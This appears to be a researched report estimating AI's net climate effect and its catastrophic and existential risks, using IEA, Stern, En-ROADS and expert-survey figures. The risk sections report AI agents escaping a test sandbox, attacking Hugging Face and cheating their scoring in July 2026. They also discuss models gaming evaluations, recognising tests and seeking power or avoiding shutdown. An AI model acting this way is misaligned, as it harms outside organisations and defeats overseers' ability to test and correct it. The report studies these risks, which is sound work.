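*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger estimate. It covers three sectors that produce nearly half of global emissions: power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. According to a London School of Economics summary of the study, AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 Gt of carbon-dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. This unit also counts other greenhouse gases, such as methane.

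New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills. Stern and colleagues estimated how much sooner low-carbon products would start to spread fast if AI made them cheaper, more attractive and easier to get. They also included improvements in how well each product works. For example, better grid management could let solar panels and wind turbines deliver up to 20% more of their possible output.

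The food estimate depends heavily on people's choices. Without extra help from AI, alternatives to meat and dairy reach 8–14% of the market. They reach 18–33% in an ambitious AI scenario and 27–50% in a highly ambitious one. AI might find a better-tasting protein and help persuade shoppers to try it. But to replace up to half of the world's meat and dairy within about ten years, companies would also have to build a huge number of new factories, and billions of people would have to change what they eat.

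Stern and colleagues' estimate is more than twice the IEA's, largely because it includes changes in what people buy, while the IEA mostly counts the energy AI could save in running existing cars, buildings and factories. Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft and PwC and by Google and BCG, partly because companies that sell AI produced them without peer review. Their range is nonetheless close to Google and BCG's 2.6–5.3 Gt, which was for 2030.

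### Slow adoption

Both estimates describe what AI could do if people used it widely, but neither includes how likely that is. In 2025 the IEA wrote that there was "currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these applications, and warned that their total effect in 2035 could be marginal.

Its 2026 report gives little reason to change that view. The IEA found some good individual projects, such as a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard and helps the grid waste less wind power. But few have spread across whole energy systems. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. AI tools also need electricity data, and only 10% of the world's electricity consumption is in places with open data policies for it. Many utilities earn a regulated return on what they spend on equipment, so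 they have a reason to build a new power line even when software could do the job more cheaply.

Investors have not filled the gap, as only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies focused on AI, according to RiEnergia. Meanwhile, the largest technology companies expect to increase their capital spending, mostly on data centres, by about 75% in 2026. If these rates of investment continue, data centres will add emissions well before AI delivers most of its emissions savings.

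### Rebound effects

A rebound effect is extra use or growth that results from greater efficiency and cancels part or all of the saving. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) traces the idea to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power.

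Direct rebound occurs when people use more of something because it has become cheaper. John Sterman of MIT and Jennifer Turliuk, who runs Koru Labs, tested this for AI in En-ROADS, a climate simulator that lets people change assumptions about energy and the economy. MIT Sloan reports that even a fourfold fall in the energy AI needs barely reduced warming in the simulation, partly because cheaper AI led to more use and partly because AI's emissions were already a small part of the total.

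Direct rebound can also reduce the enabled cuts. Self-driving cars might each use less fuel, but the IEA warns that they could draw passengers away from buses and trains. A simple formula combines this with slow adoption:

net saving = potential saving × share achieved × (1 − rebound)

If businesses achieved 40% of the IEA's 1,400 Mt of savings and rebound cancelled 30% of that, the net saving would be 392 Mt, slightly more than the 350 Mt that data centres emit. If they achieved 30%, with the same rebound, the net saving would be 294 Mt, which is less than data centres emit, so AI would increase emissions overall (own calculation).

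One fair reason to doubt the gloomier forecasts is that similar predictions about computers' energy use during the dot-com boom did not come true, because data centres became much more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't expect AI to follow the same path automatically.

Indirect rebound occurs when people spend their savings on something else. In *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* (2026), Sterman gives Walsh the example of an electric car that saves its owner thousands of dollars a year. When he asks executives what they would do with the money, they often mention a family trip to Disney World. The emissions from that trip could exceed the reduction from driving the car. AI could have the same effect across the whole economy if it raises productivity.

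### Cheaper oil and gas

Companies also use AI to find and produce fossil fuels. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's technology was to help Exxon Mobil produce an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that much oil would release about 8 Mt of carbon dioxide a year, at roughly 0.43 tonnes a barrel. About 45 deals of that size would match data centres' projected emissions in 2035 (our calculation). The net increase would be smaller, because some of the new oil would replace oil that other companies would have sold.

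Nobody has a reliable total for the emissions from these arrangements, since companies rarely disclose them. The IEA and Stern estimates of the cuts AI could enable do not subtract these emissions. The En-ROADS simulator, which Climate Interactive develops with MIT, leaves them out too, though Climate Interactive's guide *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* suggests making fossil fuels cheaper in the model as a rough substitute.

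### Growth could outweigh everything else

Without new climate policies, the En-ROADS simulator projects warming of 3.3°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. In the run that Walsh reports, AI eventually makes the world's output 25% larger, and warming rises to 3.6°C. AI's own emissions account for only about 0.1°C in the same simulator.

The 25% is an assumption. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Those listed by the IEA include one in which AI adds as little as 0.92% to output over ten years, another in which it adds 7%, and some that are much higher. More detailed modelling by the IEA and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI would raise world output in 2035 by 1.3–3.8% and energy demand by 0.9–2.6%. Energy demand rises by less than output because most of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, where each extra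 dollar of output takes relatively little energy.

If the additional energy were as carbon-intensive as today's, demand growth of 0.9–2.6% would add about 315–910 Mt to the 35,000 Mt the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024.

| AI's effect on emissions in 2035 | Mt of carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|
| Data centres (IEA) | +350 |
| Faster growth (arithmetic from the IEA's energy figures) | +315 to +910 |
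| Existing applications, if widely used (IEA) | up to −1,400 |

If emissions from growth are counted as well as those from data centres, businesses would have to achieve 48–90% of the potential savings to offset AI's emissions, instead of 25% (arithmetic). The IEA warns against adding these estimates together. Its forecast for data centres is based on equipment shipments and known projects, while its estimates of growth and savings are exploratory. The sum is still a useful check on the common claim that AI's savings will easily exceed its emissions, because that claim usually leaves out growth.

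### The carbon debt

Sterman and Turliuk (2026) argue in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI is building up a "carbon debt", because its emissions are rising now and its savings will mostly come later.

Suppose data centres emit 350 Mt a year for ten years before AI cuts any emissions, for a total of 3.5 Gt. If AI then saves the full 1,400 Mt a year while data centres keep emitting 350 Mt, it offsets the earlier emissions in just over three years. If it saves only 500 Mt a year, this takes about 23 years.

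Sterman and Turliuk point out that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality". Extra warming can melt ice and burn forests while the carbon debt lasts, and offsetting the debt later won't restore them. This is right in principle, but the amount of harm depends on the size of the debt. A debt of 3.5 Gt would warm the world by less than 0.002°C. The debt from faster growth could be far larger, and in the 25% run the IEA's potential savings would never offset it.

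Others are more hopeful about the long run. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025) expects AI to eventually cut emissions by more than it first raises them. Climate Interactive broadly agrees in its simulator guide, *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS*, but expects AI to amplify a carbon-intensive economy in the short term.

### From tonnes to degrees

Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, estimates that every 1,000 Gt causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. This makes it possible to put the estimates on one scale:

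change in warming = emissions per year × number of years × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 Gt

The table applies the formula to the 65 years from 2035 to 2100, as if each yearly rate stayed the same throughout.

| Effect | Gt a year | Change in warming by 2100 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | +0.35 | +0.01°C |
| Faster growth, using the IEA's energy figures | +0.3 to +0.9 | +0.01 to +0.03°C |
| Existing applications, if widely used | −1.4 | −0.04°C |
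| Stern and colleagues' three sectors | −3.2 to −5.4 | −0.09 to −0.16°C |

The last row is the roughest estimate, because methane leaves the air within decades and does not build up as carbon dioxide does. The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. Data centres may use more electricity after 2035, but each unit should cause less pollution as grids become cleaner. Cleaner grids would also shrink the savings, because saving clean power avoids little carbon.

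The 0.01°C of warming from data centres is a tenth of the 0.1°C that Sterman and Turliuk get from the En-ROADS simulator, partly because the simulator assumes higher emissions. According to Climate Interactive, En-ROADS starts with data centres using 810 TWh and emitting 0.4 Gt in 2026, and their emissions rise to 1.25 Gt a year by 2100. The IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, which would reach only about 570 TWh in 2026 if it grew by 17%, as it did in 2025.

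If data centre emissions rise steadily from 0.4 to 1.25 Gt a year, they will total about 61 Gt between 2026 and 2100 and add 0.03°C of warming. To add 0.1°C, data centres would have to emit about 220 Gt, or an average of 3 Gt a year (own calculation). Rounding may explain some of the remaining gap, because Walsh gives the effect only as "on the order of a tenth of a degree". The run may also have used faster AI growth than the simulator's baseline. The 0.1°C figure is best treated as a high estimate, and 0.01–0.03°C is more likely if data centres grow roughly as the IEA and Climate Interactive expect.

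Adding 0.1°C to the 3.3°C would also count the same emissions twice. Climate Interactive explains that En-ROADS already counted data centres under industry, so separating them out in July 2026 did not change its baseline temperature. But the baseline assumes no extra growth from AI, so the 0.3°C from the 25% run would add to it.

That 0.3°C works out to about 670 Gt of carbon dioxide, or roughly 9 Gt a year for 75 years. This is about a quarter of today's emissions from burning fuel, so emissions in the run rise roughly in step with output. In the IEA's models, energy demand rises about 0.7% for every 1% of extra output. At that rate, the same growth would cause closer to 0.2°C of warming, which is still several times the potential benefit of existing applications.

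### Can growth pay for its own clean-up?

Economic growth may also reduce the harm from climate change, because richer countries can afford more clean energy and better protection from floods and heat. In advanced economies, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while income per person has grown by a quarter, according to the IEA.

If the world economy is worth roughly $115 trillion a year, an extra 1.3–3.8% would be $1.5–4.4 trillion. Stern and colleagues say that the world will need at least $4 trillion of climate-related investment by 2030, but people would be free to spend the extra income on other things. At the top of the IEA's range, AI-driven growth would also raise energy demand enough to cancel the whole fall that the agency otherwise expects in advanced economies by 2035.

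The money may also go to the wrong places. Most of the extra growth would be in rich countries, China and India. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023.

The argument is stronger for adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given amount of warming. Google's Flood Hub uses machine learning to forecast floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. A warning that gets people out of a valley saves lives without changing the temperature, so an estimate of AI's effect in degrees of warming leaves out this benefit. It would also leave out the benefit of sea walls or air conditioning if economic growth paid for them in countries that lack them.

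### What a breakthrough would be worth

AI might also help scientists invent technologies that the estimates of enabled cuts don't include. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA finding that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Google DeepMind's GNoME system has identified over 2 million possible crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. AI also helped researchers at an American laboratory find a candidate material that could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%.

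If the world eventually reaches zero emissions, bringing the whole transition forward by eight months would offset the warming that data centres would cause between 2035 and 2100. Reaching every stage a year earlier would avoid about one year of today's emissions, which is 35 Gt, or 0.016°C of warming (arithmetic).

It is hard to get an invention to replace fossil fuels quickly. Sterman tested a scenario in which AI's ideas halve the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced wind and solar farms, and the climate benefit was negligible. Walsh describes the delays in taking an invention from the laboratory to a worldwide industry, including pilot projects, finance, local consent and new supply chains. AI can speed up a search for materials far more easily than it can speed up these steps.

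Data centres could slow the transition, because they compete with clean-energy projects for transformers and grid connections. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. Wind and solar projects totalling another 225 GW were waiting to connect to the same grid. Many of these projects will never be built, but their applications must still be studied. An eight-month delay to the whole transition would do as much harm as data centres' own emissions.

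### What a carbon price would change

A carbon price makes people pay for the emissions they cause. It would affect both the emissions AI causes and the emissions it saves, so the net effect is not obvious.

Cleaner energy makes AI's net effect on emissions smaller but doesn't turn an increase into a reduction. Suppose that without new policy, data centres add 350 Mt a year, faster growth adds 600 Mt, and businesses achieve 30% of the potential 1,400 Mt reduction. AI then adds 530 Mt overall. If cleaner energy halves the carbon emitted per unit of power and fuel, all three effects halve, and AI still adds 265 Mt.

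A carbon price can do that by changing how people use AI. It makes every tonne avoided worth money, so more businesses have a reason to install the software. It also weakens rebound, because the fuel for an extra journey costs more. If businesses achieved 80% of the potential and used energy that was half as carbon-intensive, AI would cut emissions by 85 Mt a year. All these figures are calculated from invented assumptions about growth, adoption and clean energy.

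If a strict cap on emissions covers the whole economy, a new data centre doesn't raise total emissions. It makes permits more expensive, and other companies have to cut their emissions to make room for it. The emissions cuts that AI makes possible don't lower the total either, but they make the cap cheaper to meet, and governments might then agree to a lower one.

A meaningful carbon price, incentives for efficiency and renewables, and honest disclosure of AI's effects could still keep warming below 2°C, according to MIT Sloan. That would be at least 1.3°C below the 3.3°C baseline, a reduction more than four times the warming that Sterman and Turliuk attribute to a 25% larger economy. The IEA also concludes that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than any growth from AI. A government worried about AI and the climate would therefore do more good by pricing carbon across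 the whole economy than by restricting data centres alone.

### The catastrophic end of climate risk

Changes of a few hundredths of a degree are tiny compared with the estimated range of 2.5–4°C for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. But a small shift in the expected temperature can change the chance of an extreme temperature by a larger proportion.

To illustrate, suppose possible warming in 2100 follows a bell curve centred on 3.3°C, with a standard deviation of 0.8°C. That spread is invented, but it is about as wide as the uncertainty over how much warming a doubling of CO2 causes would imply. The table shows the chance of passing 5°C when AI moves the centre of the curve.

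| Change in expected warming | Chance of passing 5°C (arithmetic) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | |
| +0.01°C (data centres) | 1.7% | up 3% |
| +0.1°C (AI's own emissions in En-ROADS) | 2.3% | up 36% |
| +0.3°C (25% more output) | 4.0% | up 140% |
| −0.04°C (existing applications) | 1.5% | down 12% |
| −0.16°C (Stern and colleagues' upper estimate) | 1.0% | down 40% |

A real distribution would probably have more weight at high temperatures, which would make the relative changes smaller. Passing 5°C would also not necessarily be a global catastrophe, since the number of deaths would depend on food supplies, migration and how well people adapted.

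Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. If that risk rose in proportion to the chance of passing 5°C, data centres' emissions would add about 3 in 100,000, and the growth run would add about 1.4 in 1,000 (arithmetic). The increase from data centres is too small to affect most decisions about AI. The increase from the growth run would more than double the risk, but it depends on a much richer world continuing to burn fossil fuels for the rest of the century with no new policy to limit them.

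The economy could also grow by much more than 25%, and much faster. The IEA cites a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output grows by 18% a year once AI can do everything people can. At that rate, the world economy would be 25% larger in under a year and a half. The IEA's estimates don't cover this scenario. Emissions would depend on whether the rapidly growing stock of robots and factories was used to build solar panels or gas turbines.

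## Risks AI brings that are neither pandemic nor climate

AI would be dangerous even without pandemics or climate change. People could lose control of powerful systems, criminals and governments could misuse them, and competition to build them could lead to war or leave a small group with too much power. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something nearly as bad, range from under 1% to over 10%.

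### How AI could cause a catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. Sudden loss would start with a system whose aims differ from its developers'. Developers train a system by rewarding results, and it may learn to get those results in ways they would have forbidden. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any aim, so a capable enough system might seek them without anyone asking it to and become too powerful to correct.

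People can lose control to AI gradually, by handing it one decision after another until they can no longer easily take them back. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official review of these dangers. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The review groups AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions such as loss of control, and systemic risks such as damage to jobs and human autonomy. It finds that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks.

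The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and to $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panel members most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

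Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of them will become authoritarian by 2040. Ord's definition of existential risk includes a dictatorship that AI surveillance makes permanent, even if nobody dies.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was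 scored and cheat the scoring. The researchers running the test did not know about the attack, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

These incidents show that AI agents can take harmful action against real organisations without authorisation, and that their developers can fail to notice. In February, Bengio and colleagues had already warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. After July, it is hard to argue that such behaviour occurs only in artificial laboratory scenarios.

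The incidents don't show that AI can cause a catastrophe. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into a company was close to their assigned task. They apparently wanted a better score, which is far from seeking lasting power. Defeating one company's security is also much easier than overcoming every human defence. The incidents can't be used to estimate the probability of a break-in either, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without one.

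People who work on AI safety disagree about how soon AI could become extremely dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. But he says the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

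### The main estimates

Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance that AI not aligned with human aims will cause an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%, respectively.

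AI Impacts ran a larger survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey asked people who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

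*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay-contest entry, builds an estimate from scenarios, starting with two forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. One gives a 38% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. The other gives a 46% chance that, if such a catastrophe happens, AI will cause it. Multiplying the two gives a risk of AI catastrophe of about 17%. The essay also estimates a 65% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, will arrive by 2070. Dividing 17% by 65% gives a 26% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

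The essay splits that 26% by imagining different futures. They vary in how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether AI shares human aims. For each future, the essay estimates how often a catastrophe would come from loss of control and how often humanity could recover. Loss of control causes 35% of the catastrophes, while other routes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic made worse by AI, cause 65%. But humanity fails to recover from about 63% of the loss-of-control catastrophes and only about 35% of the others. Unrecoverable catastrophes of each kind therefore make up similar shares of the total, 22% and 23%:

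existential risk from loss of control = 26% × 22% ≈ 5.7%

existential risk from other AI-related catastrophes = 26% × 23% ≈ 6.0%

The essay says its total of about 12% compares well with the 12% implied by Metaculus forecasts. This agreement is misleading because the essay took its 17% from Metaculus. The essay's 12% also applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and without that condition it works out to about 7.6%. The 6.0% includes engineered pandemics, so adding all of it to a separate pandemic estimate would count some deaths twice.

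| Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's judgement | Existential catastrophe from AI that escapes human aims | 100 years from 2020 | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Survey of AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
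| Scenario model | Existential catastrophe | If AGI arrives by 2070 | 5.7% loss of control, 6.0% other |
| 2026 expert panel | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap comes from different definitions. Ord and AI Impacts would count AI rule over billions of living people as a catastrophe, but the tournament's extinction question covered only outcomes with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

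People can also give the same number for very different levels of risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Ord's 10% covers a century, over which a 10% risk in every decade would amount to about 65%. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, and they also estimated about 10%, but he warns that they were probably repeating published polls. The agreement on 10% is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

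A small shift in opinion can double the survey's median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The median was 5% in 2023, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports 5% for both 2016 and 2022, when the question was slightly different. Across three wordings of the 2024 question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had chosen a lower figure, the median would have dropped below 10%.

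Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) presented the previous round, a reader objected that researchers who weren't worried might not have opened the survey. In the extreme case, if everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation would have answered below 10%, the true share giving at least 10% would work out to about 5%. The survey could also understate that share, since it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

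People can split the danger into the same steps and still disagree widely about the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets a total risk of 1.6%, while someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 53%. According to the 2023 essay, reviewers of an earlier model by Joseph Carlsmith all used the same steps, but their totals differed by a factor of about a million.

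Asking experts about many risks separately can raise the total risk their answers imply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe works out to 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave at most a 25% chance of an AI event by 2031 that kills as few as 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The 18 risks surely overlap, but the two panels' estimates are still hard to reconcile.

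None of these methods has a track record of predicting existential catastrophe. Even the researchers' forecasts of AI's progress are inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098.

### What makes AI different from pandemics and climate change

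Past pandemics give forecasters a rate to start from, and climate scientists can check their models against measured warming. AI has caused no global catastrophe, but its record is too short to be reassuring. After n years without an event, the highest yearly risk that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Humanity has survived natural dangers for about 300,000 years, which implies that the yearly risk of natural extinction is at most about 0.001%. Chatbots have been widely used for only four years without a catastrophe, which implies that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is at most about 53% (arithmetic). That limit also applies only to systems weaker than the ones forecasters worry about. Estimates of AI risk therefore depend mostly on arguments, and people who find different arguments convincing have little shared data to help them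 agree.

AI systems may also adapt to the measures people use against them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use, whereas carbon dioxide behaves the same whether or not anyone measures it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes every safe one. Passing the test lowers the chance of danger to about 1%, but only to about 6% if half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. Human attackers adapt too, so in this respect AI is more like bioterrorism than a natural pandemic.

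The faster a harm can spread, the less a risk estimate should assume that people will respond in time. Vaccines can arrive in time to limit a pandemic, and warming gives people decades to act, but a failure in connected software could spread within hours.

The 2026 panel's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Panel members explained that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but the rapid scenario also involves much more capable AI, so speed doesn't explain the whole difference. Some members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

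Developers can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies share its faults. If 1,000 AI systems each have a 1% chance of failing in some unusual situation, and they fail independently, about ten will fail and there is almost no chance that 50 will. If they are identical copies with the same hidden fault, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will fail together. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, so average reliability does not reveal the danger. In July, the agents also exchanged messages, so they may have influenced one another as well as sharing faults. Chin cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a tightly connected system combine into a disaster even though each part seems to work.

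An AI catastrophe may also be harder to recover from. By rough calculation, the superforecasters' medians imply that an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has an 18% chance of ending the species, about 14 times the chance for an engineered pandemic of that size. A pandemic can run out of people to infect, and survivors can rebuild, but an AI system that had taken control might prevent people from regaining it. AI therefore looks much worse relative to pandemics in estimates of existential risk than in estimates of deaths.

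Finally, AI can raise several other risks at once. An estimate of loss of control alone leaves these effects out.

### AI as a risk factor

A risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond, without being the final cause. War between great powers is a common example, because it could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or build worse ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea to AI systems no more advanced than those already in use or development.

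If governments believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate, they may cut corners on safety and spend money on the race that could have gone towards reducing other dangers. Growing tension between countries, or cyberattacks that expose an opponent's secrets, could make a nuclear first strike more likely. The tension could also encourage some states to develop biological weapons. Competition between companies could similarly weaken safety.

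AI can also weaken a society's ability to act together. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, which can spread false claims and deepen political divisions. People who distrust their government may then refuse vaccines or oppose climate policy. AI surveillance can lead to catastrophe more directly, by making it easier for a repressive state to last.

Even a small effect of this kind could kill many people. Natural pandemics are expected to kill 2.5 million people a year on average. If AI-driven mistrust raised that by 2%, a figure invented for illustration, it would add 50,000 deaths a year, the same as the average implied by Righetti's estimates for lone attackers using AI.

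Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe plausible ways AI could add to existential risk but give no probabilities. They say AI could also help people respond to such risks, and they don't try to estimate the net effect. Some of the harms they describe might also happen without AI, since countries compete over many technologies and people spread rumours without algorithms.

### The case for a negligible risk

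Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Her objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it applies equally to a claim that the risk is close to zero. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, and in July they tested whether agents break rules to reach a goal.

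Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a harmful plan on a computer still has to work in the physical world, where many steps must go right and one mistake can ruin the attempt. This weakens the case for a sudden takeover. It applies less to gradual loss of control, because people would give AI access to factories, weapons and power grids themselves.

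Other critics worry that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy, a concern quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Portfolio describes a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a researcher whose main concern is discrimination could still give extinction a 5% chance.

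Few researchers seem to dismiss the danger completely. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 7.8% said it was not at all plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30.4% said it was very plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is small, and a "major risk" could mean much less than extinction.

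The superforecasters' 0.38% is the lowest estimate in the table, but it is still about 32 times their combined estimate for extinction from natural and engineered pathogens (arithmetic). A sceptic would need to put AI's own dangers far below 0.38% to leave them out of a calculation about extinction.

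## Adding gains and losses across all catastrophic risks

The estimates so far are in deaths a year for pandemics, tonnes of carbon dioxide for the climate, and probability of extinction for AI's own dangers. Adding them requires a common unit, and expected deaths are the simplest choice.

Governments more often use money, but the answer then depends heavily on how they value a life. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of all the harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) calculated it four ways from the same projected deaths and damage. It came to $237 when he valued each life in proportion to average income in the victim's country, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in 2023, and $380 when he valued all lives equally. The other two methods, which give more weight to losses among the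 poor, produced $3,567 and $11,839.

Counting deaths avoids the need for a price, but it leaves out illness and lost income. It also involves a value judgement, because a child's death counts the same as the death of someone with a year left to live.

### From tonnes to deaths

The mortality cost of carbon is the number of deaths that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, introduced the measure and put it at 0.000226. That is one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about as much as 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. It counts extra deaths from heat, minus the deaths that milder cold prevents, between 2020 and 2100:

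mortality cost = sum over all years of (warming from the extra tonne × proportional rise in the death rate per degree × deaths expected that year anyway)

Bressler surveyed 100 studies and took the effect of temperature on death rates from three large ones. In the curve he fitted to them, each extra tenth of a degree adds more deaths than the one before. Climate change kills about 100,000 people a year at up to 2°C of warming, but over 4 million a year at 4°C. Most of the deaths therefore come late. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 would kill 226 people in all, about five of them between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100.

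The number of tonnes that causes one death also depends on how much the world warms. The figure of 4,434 tonnes assumes 4.1°C of warming by 2100. If warming is held to 2.4°C, the figure is 9,318 tonnes. Interpolating deaths per tonne linearly between the two gives about one death per 5,900 tonnes at 3.3°C, the baseline in the En-ROADS climate simulator.

Bressler's high estimate works out to one death per 1,475 tonnes. In his low estimate, warming saves lives, because deaths from cold fall by more than deaths from heat rise.

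ProPublica and the Guardian used this measure in 2025 to estimate that the Trump administration's climate policies would lead to as many as 1.3 million extra deaths, or 613,000 if the world cut emissions quickly. The EPA called the method "an exercise in moral posturing, not rigorous science" and said it relied on unvalidated extrapolations. Climate scientists defended it. The EPA is right that the uncertainty is large, but leaving the deaths out is the same as assuming there are none, which is close to the bottom of Bressler's range.

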